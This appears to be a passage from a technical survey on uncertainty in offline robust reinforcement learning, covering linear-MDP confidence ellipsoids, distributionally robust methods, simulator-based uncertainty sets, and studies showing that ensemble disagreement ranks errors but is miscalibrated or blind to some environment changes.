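Linear models make a different assumption. The next-state distribution at each pair is a mixture of $d$ unknown distributions $\mu_i$, with known weights $\phi_i(s,a)$ called features. The average next-state value is then $\phi(s,a)\cdot w$, where $w_i$ is the average value under $\mu_i$. The agent has to estimate only $d$ numbers, however many states there are. Let $\Lambda$ be the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over all records, plus a small term that makes it invertible. The confidence region around the least-squares estimate $\hat w$ is an ellipsoid:

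$$(w-\hat w)^\top\Lambda\,(w-\hat w)\le\beta^2.$$

Within the uncertainty set, the average next-state value at a state-action pair differs from its estimate by at most $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$. The square root replaces $1/\sqrt n$. Suppose there are two features, with 100 records of the first alone and four of the second alone. Ignoring the small extra term, the margins for these pairs are $0.1\beta$ and $0.5\beta$. A pair with a weight of one half on each feature has a margin of $0.255\beta$, even if it never occurred in the data.

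*Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Shi and Chi, 2024) protects against change by placing a fixed total-variation ball around each $\mu_i$. The adversary chooses the worst distribution for each feature separately, and the bound adds the features' errors, which gives $0.30\beta$ for the mixed pair. The method needs about $Cd^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, at least a factor of $d$ fewer than Blanchet and colleagues' linear result. The episodes must be independent and cover the features that the best robust policy uses in every environment in the set. The model must also be exactly linear in the given features; otherwise the ellipsoid may shrink around the wrong values.

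Another option is to build the set from simulators. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, use a finite number of simulators, for example one each for low, normal and peak demand, and let the adversary choose any mixture of them in each state. Their method comes within $\epsilon$ of the best robust policy using on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples, apart from the error of approximating the value function. The designer chooses this set, so there is no confidence level for whether it contains the real environment.

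### Neural networks and ensemble disagreement

Blanchet and colleagues' theory also covers a two-layer neural network, provided that some setting of its weights, within a fixed distance of their starting values, gives exactly the true transition probabilities. Nobody can check this for a real robot. A common substitute for a confidence set is an ensemble of several networks that learn from the same data with different random starting weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the disagreement of $M$ networks with predictions $f_m$ and mean prediction $\bar f$ as

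$$u(s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\|f_m(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\right\|^2.$$

Two offline methods from 2020 use an ensemble's uncertainty in this way. MOPO subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the reward, and MOReL ends a simulated run with a large penalty when the networks' predictions differ too much. These penalties resemble those of lower-confidence-bound methods, but no general theorem guarantees that they are at least as large as the model's error. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Five networks trained on the flat city's records would all predict a breakdown probability near 0.1, and their predictions for a bicycle in the hilly city could be just as close together and still be wrong.

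*UNIQ* (2026) takes a more favourable view, citing evidence that disagreement is low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. But it notes that the scale of disagreement depends on the task, so it adds a separate calibration step.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured this problem of scale on a published ensemble of five networks for a four-legged robot. Over predictions of 100 steps, the networks' disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6 per cent of the errors were within one standard deviation, as measured by the ensemble's spread, compared with 68 per cent for a calibrated normal distribution. One cause is that the program feeds the average prediction back to every network at each step, so the networks' differences don't build up as the errors do. When each network continued from its own predictions, the share rose to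 33 per cent. Even for a single step, the errors were larger than the spread implied. The test used one robot, one gait and ten recordings of 20 seconds, and Singh did not train a policy.

Disagreement can also fail to rank errors correctly. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.68 between disagreement and error when the data came from a policy for the task, but only 0.03 when they came from random behaviour. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested three networks that use features from camera images to predict how a block moves when a robot pushes it. Under familiar conditions, the rank correlation between the networks' disagreement and the physical error was 0.56 for one step and close to zero over long simulated runs.

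Khan and Šiljak then changed the environment. On a slippery floor, the physical error grew to 2.8 times its usual size while disagreement fell by 23 per cent. An alarm set to go off in 5 per cent of normal runs went off in only 2 per cent of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which does not affect the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. Khan and Šiljak altered the networks' inputs and found that the predictions did not use the block's responses to earlier pushes, which would reveal a change in friction. They therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble would help.

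The difference between the predicted and actual next images did double on the slippery floor. Like Lim and colleagues' check, this comparison can reveal a change only after the agent has acted, so it can prompt the agent to replan but cannot provide a certificate in advance.
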